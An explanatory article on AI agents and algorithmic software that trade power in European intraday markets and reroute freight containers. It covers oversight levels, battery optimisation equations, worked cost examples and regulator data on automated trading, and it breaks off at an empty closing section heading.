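# AI agents that act in real time in energy trading and supply-chain rerouting

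## What it means for a forecasting system to act

Power traders and freight planners have long used forecasting software. It estimates tomorrow's electricity price, the output of a wind farm or the day a ship will reach port, and a person uses the estimate to decide what to do. An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in other systems. It can send orders to a power exchange, schedule a battery's charging, or cancel space on a late ship and book space on another. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the four British regulators that make up the DRCF, makes a similar distinction. It classes a program that only looks up live information as an assistant, while an agent uses the information to plan and complete a task of several steps with limited supervision.

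### Four steps from data to consequence

A forecast estimates what will happen. A recommendation proposes a response, a decision commits to one, and execution carries it out outside the program. This division comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, listed four functions that a designer can automate, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Forecasting covers the first two. Recommending and deciding are both part of selection, but it is useful to distinguish them because a ranked list of options costs a company nothing until a person or program commits to one.

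Suppose a wind company has sold 25 megawatt-hours (MWh) for delivery between 18:00 and 18:15, but a new forecast at 17:00 predicts it will produce only 20 MWh. The forecast appears on a screen, with a recommendation below it to buy 5 MWh. The decision sets the amount to buy and the highest acceptable price, and execution is placing the order.

Suppose the forecast is wrong, and the wind holds up and the company produces all 25 after all. If the software only made forecasts, a trader who trusted another weather model might have ignored it, and the mistake would have cost nothing. If the software also decided and executed the trade, the company owns 5 MWh that it does not need. If it paid €120 per MWh and gets back €30, it loses €450 on a quarter of an hour. In freight, a false warning that a ship will be late does no harm until someone or something acts on it. Once software has acted on it,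 a container may be travelling by a slower or more expensive route for no reason.

### How companies sell power

The grid itself stores almost no electricity, so supply has to match consumption at every moment. Companies therefore trade in stages before delivery and correct their positions as their forecasts improve.

Some contracts run years ahead, but the largest short-term market is the day-ahead auction. Companies submit bids and offers for the following day without seeing one another's, and the order book closes at noon, according to EPEX SPOT (2024), one of the main European power exchanges. The auction accepts the cheapest offers first until they cover demand, and the most expensive plant needed sets the price for every accepted offer, according to *This is how the electricity market works*, a guide from Bundesnetzagentur, the German energy regulator. Most of this trading was in hourly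 blocks until SDAC (2025), the project that couples Europe's day-ahead auctions, moved every participating zone to 15-minute blocks for delivery from 1 October 2025.

The intraday market follows the auction, and companies can trade in it until shortly before delivery. An order can be matched as soon as it enters the order book. EPEX SPOT ranks competing orders by price and then by time stamp, so the earlier of two equal offers wins, which is one reason to let a computer place them. The trading deadline has also moved closer to delivery. Inside a German control area, the part of the grid that one operator runs, it is five minutes before delivery, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. For trades across borders, the European standard was 60 minutes until ACER (2025), the EU agency for energy regulators, approved a cut to 30, with exemptions for grid operators that need longer. The change took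 effect on 14 January 2026 at Austria's borders with Germany, the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Italy, according to APG's *SIDC* (2026), a notice from the Austrian grid operator.

Then trading stops, and the grid operator handles any remaining mismatch by calling on reserves, which are plants, batteries or large consumers that stand ready to raise or lower their output or consumption. In Germany, the fastest reserves must respond in full within 30 seconds, and the two slower kinds within five and 15 minutes respectively.

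A company is billed afterwards for its imbalance, the gap between what it scheduled to supply or use and what it actually did. In Germany, every producer and consumer belongs to a balancing group, a kind of energy account that a responsible company has to keep level. A group that strays from its schedule pays towards the reserves. The Bundesnetzagentur likens this to a penalty. Britain applies the same principle in half-hour periods. A supplier whose customers used more than it had bought must buy the difference from the grid, and one that bought too much must sell the surplus back, according to *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner’s Guide* from Elexon, the company that settles British imbalances.

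### What a trading agent does and does not control

A trading agent works for one company, using that company's money and sometimes its power plants. It does not control the grid. The grid operator keeps the system in balance and, as Swissgrid notes of its own role in Switzerland, does not run the intraday market. The company may not own any power plants. British rules, for example, allow banks and other "non-physical traders" to buy power and resell it.

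The system's trades still affect physical equipment. EPEX SPOT passes completed trades to a clearing house, which reports them to the grid operator four times an hour as part of each company's schedule. The company then has to run its plants and batteries to match the schedule, or pay for the imbalance. A sale at 17:40 can therefore lead the company to increase a turbine's output at 18:00.

Contracts directly shape what power plants do, and the effect is visible in the grid's frequency. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, slightly faster when generation exceeds consumption and slightly slower when it falls short. Consumption changes smoothly through the day, but companies trade generation in blocks, so many plants change their output together when one block ends and the next begins, and the frequency jumps. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann and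 colleagues, 2026) used the move to 15-minute auction blocks to test this, comparing second-by-second measurements from October to December 2025 with the same months of 2024. The time the grid spent 75 millihertz or more above its target fell from 2.23 hours to 0.61, and the time it spent at least that far below fell from 3.49 hours to 1.70.

A before-and-after comparison over one quarter cannot rule out other causes, and the improvement was less clear for the most extreme deviations. However, a dip at 22:00 that persisted after the reform supports the explanation. Böttcher and colleagues suspect that this dip comes from wind turbines slowing down to meet night-time noise limits, which a change in trading blocks would not affect. The companies moved the frequency unintentionally by following their contracts, and an agent that writes contracts affects it in the same way.

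Since 2026, the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid has paid companies whose deviations from schedule help the system and charged those whose deviations hurt it. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Belgium, where the grid operator publishes a price signal in real time and companies respond with their batteries or wind farms. The operator saves money but gives up direct control. According to the study, the system starts to oscillate when the companies' combined response is larger than the gap between supply and demand.

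### How freight moves and changes route

Freight runs on agreements between companies, with no central auction or single operator. The shipper is the business that needs goods moved, often a manufacturer or a retailer. The carrier runs the ship, aircraft, train or lorry. Often a forwarder arranges the journey for the shipper and buys space from carriers. A booking reserves space on a particular departure. Many sea routes have no direct service, so a container changes ships at a port of transfer. Shippers and forwarders keep their orders, rates, bookings and documents in transport-management software. This software can also send bookings and changes to carriers electronically, which gives an agent a way to act.

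A container of furniture might travel from Vietnam to Hamburg with a change of ship in Singapore. If the first ship runs three days late, the container misses the second. Somebody then has to choose between waiting for the next sailing, paying another carrier to take it from Singapore, and sending replacement stock by air. An agent that reroutes the container does so by changing which ship the company pays to carry it. The agent also has to change the lorry booking in Hamburg, the customs papers and the delivery slot at the warehouse, or it will solve one problem and create several smaller ones.

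In most supply chains, people still do this work, reading alerts in one system and typing the response into another. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that agents can detect a disruption, weigh the options and respond in minutes, a process that once took days. They offer no measurements for this, and Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, which sells business software. Still, much of the delay comes from people waiting for one another, and software can plausibly remove that part, though it cannot make a ship arrive sooner.

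### Four kinds of decision software

The program that decides may be simple. A fixed rule links a condition to an action, such as discharging the battery when the price passes €150. An optimiser calculates the best plan from a mathematical description of costs and constraints, such as battery capacity or sailing times between ports, and the plan is only as good as that description. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read instructions, emails and contracts, plan a series of steps and operate other software to complete them. The DRCF counts any of these as an agent if it takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions.

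A single system can combine optimisers, reinforcement learning and language models. In *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lou, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated a neighbourhood market in which households and businesses with their own generation trade power every 15 minutes. They argue that optimisers alone need precise models that are hard to obtain in practice, and that reinforcement learning alone struggles when the network imposes strict physical limits. So they had language models write the optimisation code for each participant, ran that code to produce examples of good decisions, and trained reinforcement-learning agents to imitate them. These agents achieved lower costs and broke voltage limits less often than agents trained by the standard methods. The language models were used only to help train the agents, which did the trading. When a company advertises "AI trading",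 it therefore helps to ask which component places the order.

### How much a person sees

The owner of any such system can choose how closely people oversee it. With sign-off, a person approves a particular action before it takes effect. Under supervision by exception, the agent acts alone and a person sees only the cases that cross a set threshold, such as any reroute that costs more than €5,000. Under full autonomy, no individual case goes to a person, although someone may watch the logs and be able to switch the system off.

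*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales of autonomy to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely, and adopts a newer one for AI agents. The newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), names five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The "approver" hears from the agent only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential enough to need consent, which is close to supervision by exception. Approval of every action belongs lower on the scale, nearer the "operator". The "observer" can only read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

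More usefully, they argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A company can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a crude rule run unattended for years. When it buys a better model, it still has to decide how much the model may do alone.

Sign-off is also less clear-cut than its definition suggests. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an article by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes a procurement director who approves a supplier from a ranked list. The director has the authority to choose, but the software has already determined which suppliers appear and which comes first, so the list is partly a recommendation and partly a decision.

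### Time, cost and the chance to undo

How much supervision makes sense depends heavily on how long there is to decide, how much harm an error would do, and whether anyone can reverse the action, all of which differ between energy trading and freight rerouting.

In power trading, time is short and the deadline is fixed. The wind company that learned of its shortfall at 17:00 can trade until 17:55 within its own control area, but only until 17:30 across a border with the new deadline. A person can comfortably review one such order, but it is much harder to review a new set for every quarter-hour of the day as prices and forecasts keep moving. Freight usually allows hours or days, because the deadline is when the ship sails or the terminal stops accepting containers. Speed matters in freight mainly when many shippers want the same few spaces, as after a port closure.

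An error in power trading costs money almost at once, and the amount can be extreme. Next Kraftwerke, a German power trader, gives the permitted price range on the intraday market as minus €9,999 to plus €9,999 per MWh. An order for 10 megawatts over one quarter-hour is 2.5 MWh, so at the upper limit it would cost just under €25,000. A program that repeated the mistake in all 96 quarter-hours of a day would spend about €2.4 million. Prices are normally nowhere near the limit, so these figures are a ceiling rather than a typical loss. In Britain, if a company cannot pay its imbalance charges and the security it has lodged does not cover them, the other market participants share the cost. The cost of a freight error is harder to estimate. The extra transport charge may be a small part of it, and the rest depends on what was in the container. A delay can do much more harm if the container held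 a component that a factory needs to keep running than if it held garden chairs.

A power trader normally cannot withdraw a completed trade but can offset it with an opposite trade at the current price while the market is open. Once the market closes, the position is final. In Britain, a company can correct the contract volumes it has reported until the half-hour they apply to begins. After that, Elexon will not change them unless the settlement process itself has failed. Freight decisions become hard to reverse more gradually. A shipper can often cancel a booking before loading, sometimes for a fee. Once the container is aboard, it stays there at least until the next port, and getting it off early means finding it among thousands of others, paying for the crane and booking another ship.

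## How an automated energy trader works

An automated power trader repeats one cycle all day. It reads new data, updates its forecasts, works out the best plan for the power plant or battery it trades for, and sends orders to the exchange. When some of those orders trade, the company's position changes, so the program updates the plan. The market closes shortly before delivery, and the plan becomes an instruction to physical equipment. A battery is a clear example because its owner has to decide both when to buy and when to sell.

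### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a company owns a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 10 MW and store 20 MWh. Its trading program receives the exchange's order book, weather forecasts, figures from the grid operator, notices of power-plant outages and the battery's charge level. Some programs take in hundreds of inputs, according to *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), a market study by the Dutch energy regulator, ACM. They combine information about supply and demand with market data, such as current prices and how sharply prices have moved.

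A forecasting model turns these inputs into an expected price for each remaining quarter-hour of the day. If the company also owned a wind farm, the program would forecast the farm's output too. Each new weather forecast can change the plan.

The program then chooses how much to charge or discharge in each quarter-hour. It may use an optimiser or a policy trained by reinforcement learning to go straight from a description of the situation to an action.

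The program then places its orders. Suppose it plans to sell 8.8 MW in each of the two hours from 18:00 to 20:00. In each hour, buyers bid €80 per MWh for the first 4 MW, €76 for the next 4 MW, and €70 for the rest. If the program sold all 8.8 MW at once, it would receive €77.27 per MWh on average. It can instead sell 4 MW, wait for new buyers at about €80, and then sell more, which traders call slicing. If those buyers appear, the company earns about €24 more in each hour, but if the price drops during the wait, it may earn less than it would have by selling at once.

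ACM describes two common ways to split an order. A program can release equal portions over a fixed period, or it can keep its average price close to the market's by selling more when the market is busy. Several companies told the regulator that they also keep their trades below a set percentage of the market total to avoid moving the price against themselves.

The exchange reports each completed trade, or fill. An order may fill completely, partly or not at all. If the program has sold only 5 of its 8.8 MW, the other 3.8 MW is still free for a different hour, and the next plan has to account for it. The program may cancel the unfilled part, change its price or leave it in the order book.

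When trading closes for a quarter-hour, the program adds up everything the company has bought and sold for it. The program sends the balance, which the battery must deliver, to the battery's control system, a step known as dispatch. The control system has its own protective limits and may hold the battery back, for example because the cells are too hot. If it does, the company pays for the imbalance between what it traded and what the battery delivered.

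### The battery problem as equations

For each quarter-hour t, let p(t) be the price in euros per MWh, c(t) the energy the company buys to charge the battery, d(t) the energy it sells, and s(t) the energy in store at the end, known as the state of charge. The last three are in MWh. Let w be the cost of wear for each MWh sold, and η the share of energy that survives each passage into or out of the battery. The optimiser has to choose every c(t) and d(t) under these conditions:

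- **Objective:** maximise the sum, over all t, of p(t) × [d(t) − c(t)] − w × d(t)
- **State of charge:** s(t) = s(t−1) + η × c(t) − d(t) ÷ η
- **Storage limit:** 0 ≤ s(t) ≤ 20
- **Power limit:** 0 ≤ c(t) ≤ 2.5 and 0 ≤ d(t) ≤ 2.5
- **One direction at a time:** c(t) × d(t) = 0

The objective is sales revenue minus the cost of charging and wear. The state-of-charge equation links each quarter-hour to the one before. Finding the highest price is therefore not enough, because energy sold at 18:00 is no longer available at 20:00. The 10 MW power limit equals 2.5 MWh per quarter-hour.

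The efficiency η appears twice because the battery loses energy when it charges and again when it discharges. If η is about 0.938, 20 MWh from the grid becomes 18.76 MWh stored and 17.6 MWh returned to the grid, or 88% of what the company bought.

The last condition is needed because charging and discharging together wastes energy, and when prices are far enough below zero, the market pays companies to waste it. With these numbers, an optimiser without the condition would plan to do both at once whenever the price fell below about minus €73, which the battery cannot do. The company also has to put a value on energy left over at the end of the day. Otherwise the optimiser treats it as worthless and empties the battery at almost any price that covers the wear.

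The cost of wear, w, is the least certain number here. Every cycle ages the cells, but the company isn't billed for this, so it has to estimate w. If the estimate is too low, the program wears the battery out on trades that earn almost nothing. It skips profitable trades if the estimate is too high. With w at €10 and a charging price of €25, a sale has to bring in more than €38.41 per MWh to be worth making.

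Lou and colleagues used nearly the same equations in their simulated neighbourhood market, but they included the cost of battery wear during both charging and discharging. Each agent followed a learned policy that took ten numbers as input, including the time, the grid's buying and selling prices, the battery's charge and the local voltage, and returned settings for the agent's generators, battery and flexible consumption. During training, the agent received a score that fell as costs rose and fell further when voltage left the permitted range.

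An optimiser cannot return a plan that breaks a limit written into its equations. A learned policy is only penalised for breaking the limit during training, so it may still propose doing so in a situation that training did not cover. A company that uses a learned policy therefore needs separate software to restrict each proposed action to what the battery can do. The law firm Reed Smith says machine-learning algorithms may also make less reliable decisions in extreme market conditions, which are rare and may be missing from the training data.

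Neither method captures the whole task of trading. In the simulation by Lou and colleagues, a formula set the price between neighbours at a fixed point between the grid's two tariffs, so the agents never had to find a buyer. The German grid operator 50Hertz (2025) ran a battery optimisation model on auction prices from June 2024 to July 2025, on the grounds that continuous intraday trading cannot be simulated. An auction sets one price for each block of time, whereas the price in continuous trading depends on which orders are in the book at that moment and how other traders react to yours. Results from models like these are therefore weak evidence of how well a program places orders.

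### A sale, a buyback and a second sale

At midday, when solar power is plentiful, the battery charges 20 MWh at €25 per MWh. The program sells the 17.6 MWh that the battery can return at €80 per MWh, for delivery between 18:00 and 20:00. After subtracting €176 for battery wear, the company expects to earn €732.

At 16:30, a new forecast shows strong wind arriving early in the evening and dying down after 20:00. The price for the 18:00 to 20:00 block drops to €50, and the price for 20:00 to 22:00 rises to €95. The program buys back its first sale at €50 and sells the same energy in the later block.

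| | First plan | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 20 MWh to charge, at €25 | −€500 | −€500 |
| Sell 17.6 MWh for 18:00–20:00, at €80 | +€1,408 | +€1,408 |
| Buy back 17.6 MWh for 18:00–20:00, at €50 | | −€880 |
| Sell 17.6 MWh for 20:00–22:00, at €95 | | +€1,672 |
| Wear on 17.6 MWh, at €10 | −€176 | −€176 |
| **Total** | **€732** | **€1,524** |

The battery still discharges only once, so the cost of wear stays the same. The company trades 52.8 MWh that evening to deliver 17.6.

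A company that sold only the later block, at €95, would have earned €996. The other €528 came from selling at €80 and buying back at €50. Whoever bought at €80 now holds power worth €30 less per MWh.

Both prices were already in the order book at 16:30, so the program only had to check that the swap would be profitable and did not need to predict anything. If prices had moved the other way, it would have kept the first sale. Battery owners therefore benefit from volatile prices, because each movement may offer a better plan and they can ignore the movements that do not.

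The swap takes two trades, and the price may change between them. If the program buys back at €50 but the later price falls to €40 before it can sell, the total is €556, less than if it had done nothing. It could sell the later block first, but until the buyback went through, the company would have sold twice as much as the battery could deliver. The gain from a swap also has to cover exchange fees and the difference between the best buying and selling prices, so the program should ignore small price gaps.

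### What speed is worth

The swap earned the owner an extra €792, which is 17.6 MWh multiplied by the €45/MWh price gap between the two blocks.

If a human trader spots the same opportunity ten minutes later, after other companies' trades have narrowed the gap to €20, the swap adds €352 and the delay costs the company €440. If the gap had stayed at €45, the delay would have cost nothing. The value of speed therefore depends on how quickly competitors act, and it rises as more of them automate.

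Much of the advantage comes from monitoring many prices at once, rather than from speed. A person could easily carry out this one swap, but a day's 96 quarter-hours form 4,560 possible pairs, and a profitable gap could open between any two of them at any time. A program can check every pair after each price change, even if that takes several seconds.

The swap also helps the grid, because it moves energy from hours when it is worth €50 to hours when supply is tighter and it is worth €95. But if another battery would have made the same shift a second later, being first only decides which owner gets the money. The profits of fast traders are therefore a poor measure of how much their speed helps the power system.

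### What counts as algorithmic trading

ACM distinguishes three types of algorithm by the part of the cycle they automate. A signal generator produces a prediction or advice for a human trader or another program. An execution algorithm carries out a decision made elsewhere, choosing how to place the orders within given price and volume limits. A trading algorithm, which ACM describes as a signal generator connected directly to an execution algorithm, also decides whether to trade.

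In the battery example, a signal generator would show the €45 gap on a screen. If a trader then ordered the swap, an execution algorithm could split the orders into smaller ones. A trading algorithm would detect the gap and place the orders without waiting for a trader. Because it commits the company to a decision, it is the type closest to an AI agent.

Any of the three can be simple or complex. The simplest follow a fixed rule. Others keep the rule but update its numbers as new data arrives. Machine-learning algorithms work out the rule itself, usually from historical data, including which inputs matter and how much weight to give them.

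EU law defines algorithmic trading more broadly than the phrase "AI trading" suggests. The definition comes from REMIT, the regulation against insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale energy markets, which legislators revised in 2024. It covers trading in which a computer algorithm, with limited or no human intervention, automatically determines individual parameters of an order, including whether to place it and its timing, price and quantity. Managing an order after submission also counts. Software falls outside the definition if it only passes orders to an exchange, processes them without setting any parameters, or confirms completed trades.

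A fixed rule without learning can therefore qualify. So can a slicing tool that works on a trader's explicit instruction, because it determines the timing and size of each order. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) confirms that the notification duty for algorithmic trading covers programs that companies build themselves, products they buy from vendors, and the automatic slicing functions that some exchanges offer. A signal generator that only advises a person appears not to qualify, since the person sets the order. ACM did not rule on how its three types fit the law and left that guidance to ACER.

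### Why companies automate, and why some do not

Automation and efficiency were the reasons companies gave ACM most often. A Dutch trader can buy or sell 168 intraday products for each delivery day: 24 hourly, 48 half-hourly and 96 quarter-hourly. As wind and solar power grow, companies have to correct their positions more often and closer to delivery. Some told the regulator that they would need too many staff if people made every decision in the quarter-hourly products. Companies also mentioned forecasting, risk management, speed, profit and better use of their power plants.

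Companies may also automate because their rivals have, even if they had not planned to. Some interviewees found manual trading increasingly difficult, if not impossible, in certain markets. Ready-made programs make automating easier, but of the 15 companies that told ACM where their algorithms came from, eight had developed all of them in-house, six combined their own with purchased ones, and one relied entirely on a supplier.

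The surveyed companies that still traded manually cited the cost of computer systems and expertise, or saw no need for algorithms. One company thought algorithms were less suitable for commodities than for shares, and of little value to traders who deal in physical energy. That view is more plausible for gas than for power, because gas has fewer short-term products and less volatile prices, so a person has more time to react. None of the companies used algorithms for trades outside an exchange.

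The survey roughly shows which types are common. Of the 12 respondents that used or were developing algorithms for power, about nine had execution algorithms, and about as many had signal generators and trading algorithms. In gas, six of eight had execution algorithms, but only three had either of the other types. Companies used machine learning mostly for signals and, in power, for trading algorithms as well.

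These are small numbers. Only about a fifth of the companies ACM approached replied, and the power traders among them were larger than average, so they may well have been more automated too. ACM also held 12 interviews, but did not analyse trading data or inspect any algorithms. The study is better evidence of why companies automate than of how many have done so.

### How much trading is automated

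Automated systems carried out 44% of trading by volume on EPEX SPOT in 2020 and 70% in 2024. ACER takes these figures from the *Financial Times* and was still citing the 2024 share in its review of the first quarter of 2026. The figures do not separate decisions made by people from those made by software. If a person decides to sell 50 MWh and an execution algorithm places the orders, the trade may well count as automated.

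Companies that own no power plants do a large share of the trading. One exchange told ACM that they accounted for about half of the volume on its intraday power market, or about 30% when the day-ahead auction was included.

Activity has grown even faster than the automated share. The number of transactions reported to ACER rose from one million a day in 2015 to over 30 million in 2025, even without data from the platform that connects Europe's intraday markets. ACER also publishes a wider count that includes orders as well as completed trades. For continuously traded electricity contracts, this count rose from 5.1 billion records in 2023 to 7.9 billion in 2024 and 13.9 billion in 2025, a 76% increase in the final year, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* for the last quarter of 2025. Across all electricity and gas contracts, ACER was collecting more than 54 million records a day according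 to that issue, and more than 80 million according to the next.

ACER writes that the total number of records grew by 57% in 2025, but the totals in its table rose from 11.3 billion to 19.8 billion, which is an increase of 75%. Part of the rise in gas records may come from a change in how companies report options, which does not affect the electricity figures.

The amount of energy traded grew much more slowly. Intraday electricity volumes in ACER's data rose 22%, from 643 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 to 783 TWh in 2025. (One TWh is a million megawatt-hours, and these figures count purchases and sales separately.) EEX Group (2026), which owns EPEX SPOT, reported 24.3 TWh of intraday trading for June 2026, 19% more than a year earlier. So companies now send many more messages for each megawatt-hour they trade.

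The order-to-trade ratio measures this directly. ACER divides the number of orders by the number of trades, counting each submission, change and cancellation as an order. The ratio rose fairly steadily in continuous intraday electricity trading between 2016 and 2025. It rose exponentially for the main Dutch gas contract.

In Finland, few of these orders lead to a trade. *Intraday-markkinan likviditeetti* (Eronen, 2026), a presentation from the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, gives about 730,000 intraday orders a day for May 2025, totalling about 0.7 TWh a day. Intraday trades on the exchanges Nord Pool and EPEX SPOT averaged less than 0.02 TWh a day over the year. Much of the difference probably comes from programs that keep withdrawing and repricing orders for the same energy as the market moves.

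This activity is sometimes too fast for anyone to follow on a screen. Nord Pool's *Ensuring SIDC Continuous Trading Stability Through Effective and Fair Corrective Measures* (2026) analysed about 87 million changes to the buying side of the order book in Germany and Denmark over five days in February 2026, an average of about 200 a second. Nord Pool reports that since 2024, order volumes on the shared European platform have been well above the levels its designers planned for. Among other remedies, it proposes limiting each company to 50 order transactions a second at peak times, which implies that some companies already exceed that rate.

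Rising message counts are only indirect evidence of automation, because more volatile weather and shorter trading blocks also give companies reasons to trade more often. But people typing orders could not produce 200 changes a second. ACER (2026) says algorithmic trading often runs "at speeds and volumes beyond human capacity".

### What language models do on trading desks

Most of this automation does not depend on large language models. The consultancy BCG finds that power desks use AI mainly for prediction, optimisation and automation. It places language models and the agents built on them in the work around the trade, where people work with text and delays come from passing documents between them.

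Some of that work is research. A language model can summarise market news, interpret a market rule, help test a strategy on past data or explain why the day's profit changed. Its output goes to a person, who decides whether to act on it.

Agents can also prepare actions. In BCG's main example, an agent reads a broker's message and picks out the proposed terms. It checks that the company has approved the product and the trading partner, fills in the trade entry, and runs basic risk and credit checks. It then sends the entry to someone for approval and drafts the confirmation. BCG expects agents to be especially useful for liquefied natural gas, where a single cargo involves long contracts and many approvals. An agent can check whether a contract allows the company to send a ship to a different port and pass any problem to the right person.

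BCG's agents may update some records themselves, but its article does not describe a language model that sends orders to a power exchange on its own. There are practical reasons to keep language models out of execution. An optimiser can solve the battery problem quickly and gives the same answer each time, whereas a language model is slower and may answer differently on a second run. For a calculation with exact limits, the optimiser also costs less to run and is easier to check.

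This evidence does not rule out that language models trade power somewhere. BCG sells advice on such projects, names no company whose desk works this way, and partly describes what agents could do in future. ACER's figures do not settle the question, because they do not separate language models from other software. A trading company with a profitable agent of this kind would also have little reason to announce it.

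A language model can affect trades without placing any. Suppose a notice says that a 900 MW power plant will be offline until 22:00, but the model misreads this as 20:00 and passes the wrong time to the price forecast. The forecast rises, the optimiser moves the battery's discharge to an earlier hour, and an execution algorithm sells the power too early, even though every step after the misreading worked correctly. If the company requires approval only just before execution, the reviewer would see a reasonable order at a reasonable price, with no sign that it was based on a misread notice.

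## How an automated rerouting system works

A rerouting system repeats much the same cycle as an automated power trader, but with different data. An exchange publishes prices as numbers, while news of a strike or a closed port usually arrives as text in press reports, union statements and emails from carriers. Freight systems therefore rely more on language models than power-trading systems do.

Suppose a container of machine parts is on a ship that will call at Rotterdam and then at Hamburg, where a factory needs the parts. Dockworkers in Hamburg may go on strike on Friday.

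### From a warning to a list of routes

The system first has to detect the problem. Ships broadcast their position, speed and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). A forecasting model combines these reports with weather and port data to predict when each ship will arrive. A language model reads the news and turns an article about the dockworkers into a short record with a port, a start date and a likely length, which other programs can use. It also has to recognise when ten articles repeat one union statement, or the system will count the same evidence ten times.

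Next, the system looks up which shipments the strike would affect. This is mostly an ordinary database search for containers due in Hamburg on those dates. A language model helps when an important detail appears only in an email or a scanned document, for example that the factory has a week's stock left.

A route-search program then looks for alternatives in the carriers' timetables. It links sailings, trains and lorry journeys into complete routes, and drops any that would miss a connection or have no power supply for a refrigerated container. This step needs optimisation software, because a language model can produce a plausible route that no ship sails. In this case, the search finds that the container can come off the ship in Rotterdam and continue by train, which costs €2,000 more and takes two days longer.

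### Comparing the cost of waiting and rerouting

Each day of delay costs €1,500, and a strike would last 10 days. Rerouting costs €2,000 plus two days' delay, so €5,000 in all, whether or not the strike happens. Leaving the container on the ship costs €15,000 if there is a strike and nothing if there isn't. At a 20% chance of a strike, leaving it there costs an average of €3,000, and at 40% it costs €6,000. The two options cost the same on average when the chance is one third.

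The same comparison works for any cargo. Let p be the chance of a strike, L its length in days, D the cost of each day late, R the extra transport cost and a the number of days that rerouting adds. Rerouting is cheaper on average when:

p × L × D > R + a × D

Dividing both sides by L × D gives the threshold:

p > R ÷ (L × D) + a ÷ L

For the machine parts, the threshold is 13.3% plus 20%, or one third. For garden chairs that cost only €300 a day to delay, it is 87%. The 20% is the same for every cargo because rerouting always adds a fifth of the delay that a strike would cause. If the chance of a strike is below 20%, rerouting therefore costs more on average, however urgent the goods are.

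If the company has 50 containers on the ship and the train has room for 20, an optimiser can work out which containers should get the space. At a 40% chance of a strike, rerouting saves an average of 2 × D − €2,000 per container, where D is the daily cost of delay. The average saving is €1,000 for the machine parts and €8,000 for a component that costs €5,000 a day to delay.

The choice depends on how much risk the company will accept as well as on the average cost. At a 30% chance, waiting is €500 cheaper on average, but three times in ten it costs €15,000. A company that cannot risk stopping the factory may reasonably pay for the train.

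The company may also be able to postpone the decision. Suppose the union will announce its decision on Tuesday and the ship reaches Rotterdam on Wednesday. If the company reroutes only when the union confirms the strike, it pays €5,000 in 40% of cases, or €2,000 on average. A program that only compares rerouting now with never rerouting would miss this option. But the train may be full by Tuesday if other shippers are waiting for the same announcement, and the carrier may need more notice to unload a container early.

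### How bad data flips the decision

Suppose the system estimates a 40% chance of a strike when the true chance is 20%, perhaps because the language model misread "members will vote on a strike" as "members have voted to strike". The system then spends €5,000 to avoid an average loss of €3,000.

An old ship position can have the same effect. If the last radio report is 36 hours old and the system treats it as current, the ship appears a day and a half further from port than it is. It may reach Hamburg in time to unload before the strike, or it may already have left Rotterdam. In the last row below, the next chance to unload adds six days instead of two, for the same transport charge.

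| | Average cost of waiting | Cost of rerouting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's calculation, at a 40% chance | €6,000 | €5,000 | Reroute |
| The true chance is 20% | €3,000 | €5,000 | Wait |
| The ship will unload before the strike | €0 | €5,000 | Wait |
| The ship has already left Rotterdam | €6,000 | €11,000 | Wait |

The system's arithmetic is correct, so checking the calculation would not reveal any of these errors. A reviewer would need to see how old the position is and which sentence led to the 40%. Even then, a single strike cannot show whether 40% was a good estimate. The company has to record many forecasts and check whether strikes followed in about 40% of the cases the system rated at 40%.

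A rerouting system can easily detect old ship positions if it stores a time with each one and requests a newer report before it acts. Missing positions are harder to detect. On 15 June 2026, tracking data showed no significant tanker crossings of the Strait of Hormuz, the entrance to the Persian Gulf. Yet ships had been carrying oil along Oman's coast for weeks without transmitting their positions, according to MarineLink's *Global Shippers* (2026). Some ships also transmit false positions, which the system cannot detect by checking timestamps.

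### Approval, rebooking and what the company cannot undo

Before it books anything, the system checks whether it is authorized to make the booking. A fixed rule suits this step better than a language model, because the same request should always get the same answer. The rule also has to specify whether a spending limit applies to each container or to the total. The €2,000 train charge is well within a limit of €5,000 per container, but the same change for 20 containers costs €40,000.

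The system then reserves the new space before giving up the old, so that a refusal does not leave the container without a route. It asks the carrier to unload in Rotterdam, books the train, cancels the lorry in Hamburg and corrects the customs papers. Ordinary software can send these changes between companies that have connected their systems. For other companies, a language model can email the changes and read the replies, but it must not mistake an acknowledgement for a confirmed booking.

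Finally, the system enters the new arrival date in the stock records, and a language model drafts a message to the factory. If the records are wrong, a program that reorders stock may buy replacements for parts that are already on their way.

If the union calls off the strike an hour later, the company can correct the stock records and probably cancel the train, perhaps for a fee. It may not get the lorry slot back if another customer has taken it. It can send the factory a second message, but by then the factory may have rescheduled its production or bought parts elsewhere. Once the container is ashore in Rotterdam and the ship has sailed, the original journey is no longer possible.

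A carrier's terms can make a choice costly to reverse before the container moves. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stranded cargo bound for the Gulf, Maersk's *Existing Ocean bookings and Cargo in transist, and landbridge solutions* (2026) offered customers three options: store the container until the ship could complete the voyage, return it to its origin, or send it to a new destination. Storage carried an emergency charge of $1,800 to $3,800 per container. Customers who chose a return or a new destination avoided this charge if they decided before the container reached the region and more than 72 hours before its planned unloading. They then paid only the standard fee for the change and any extra freight. Customers who chose storage and later changed their minds still owed the emergency charge.

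### What companies have deployed

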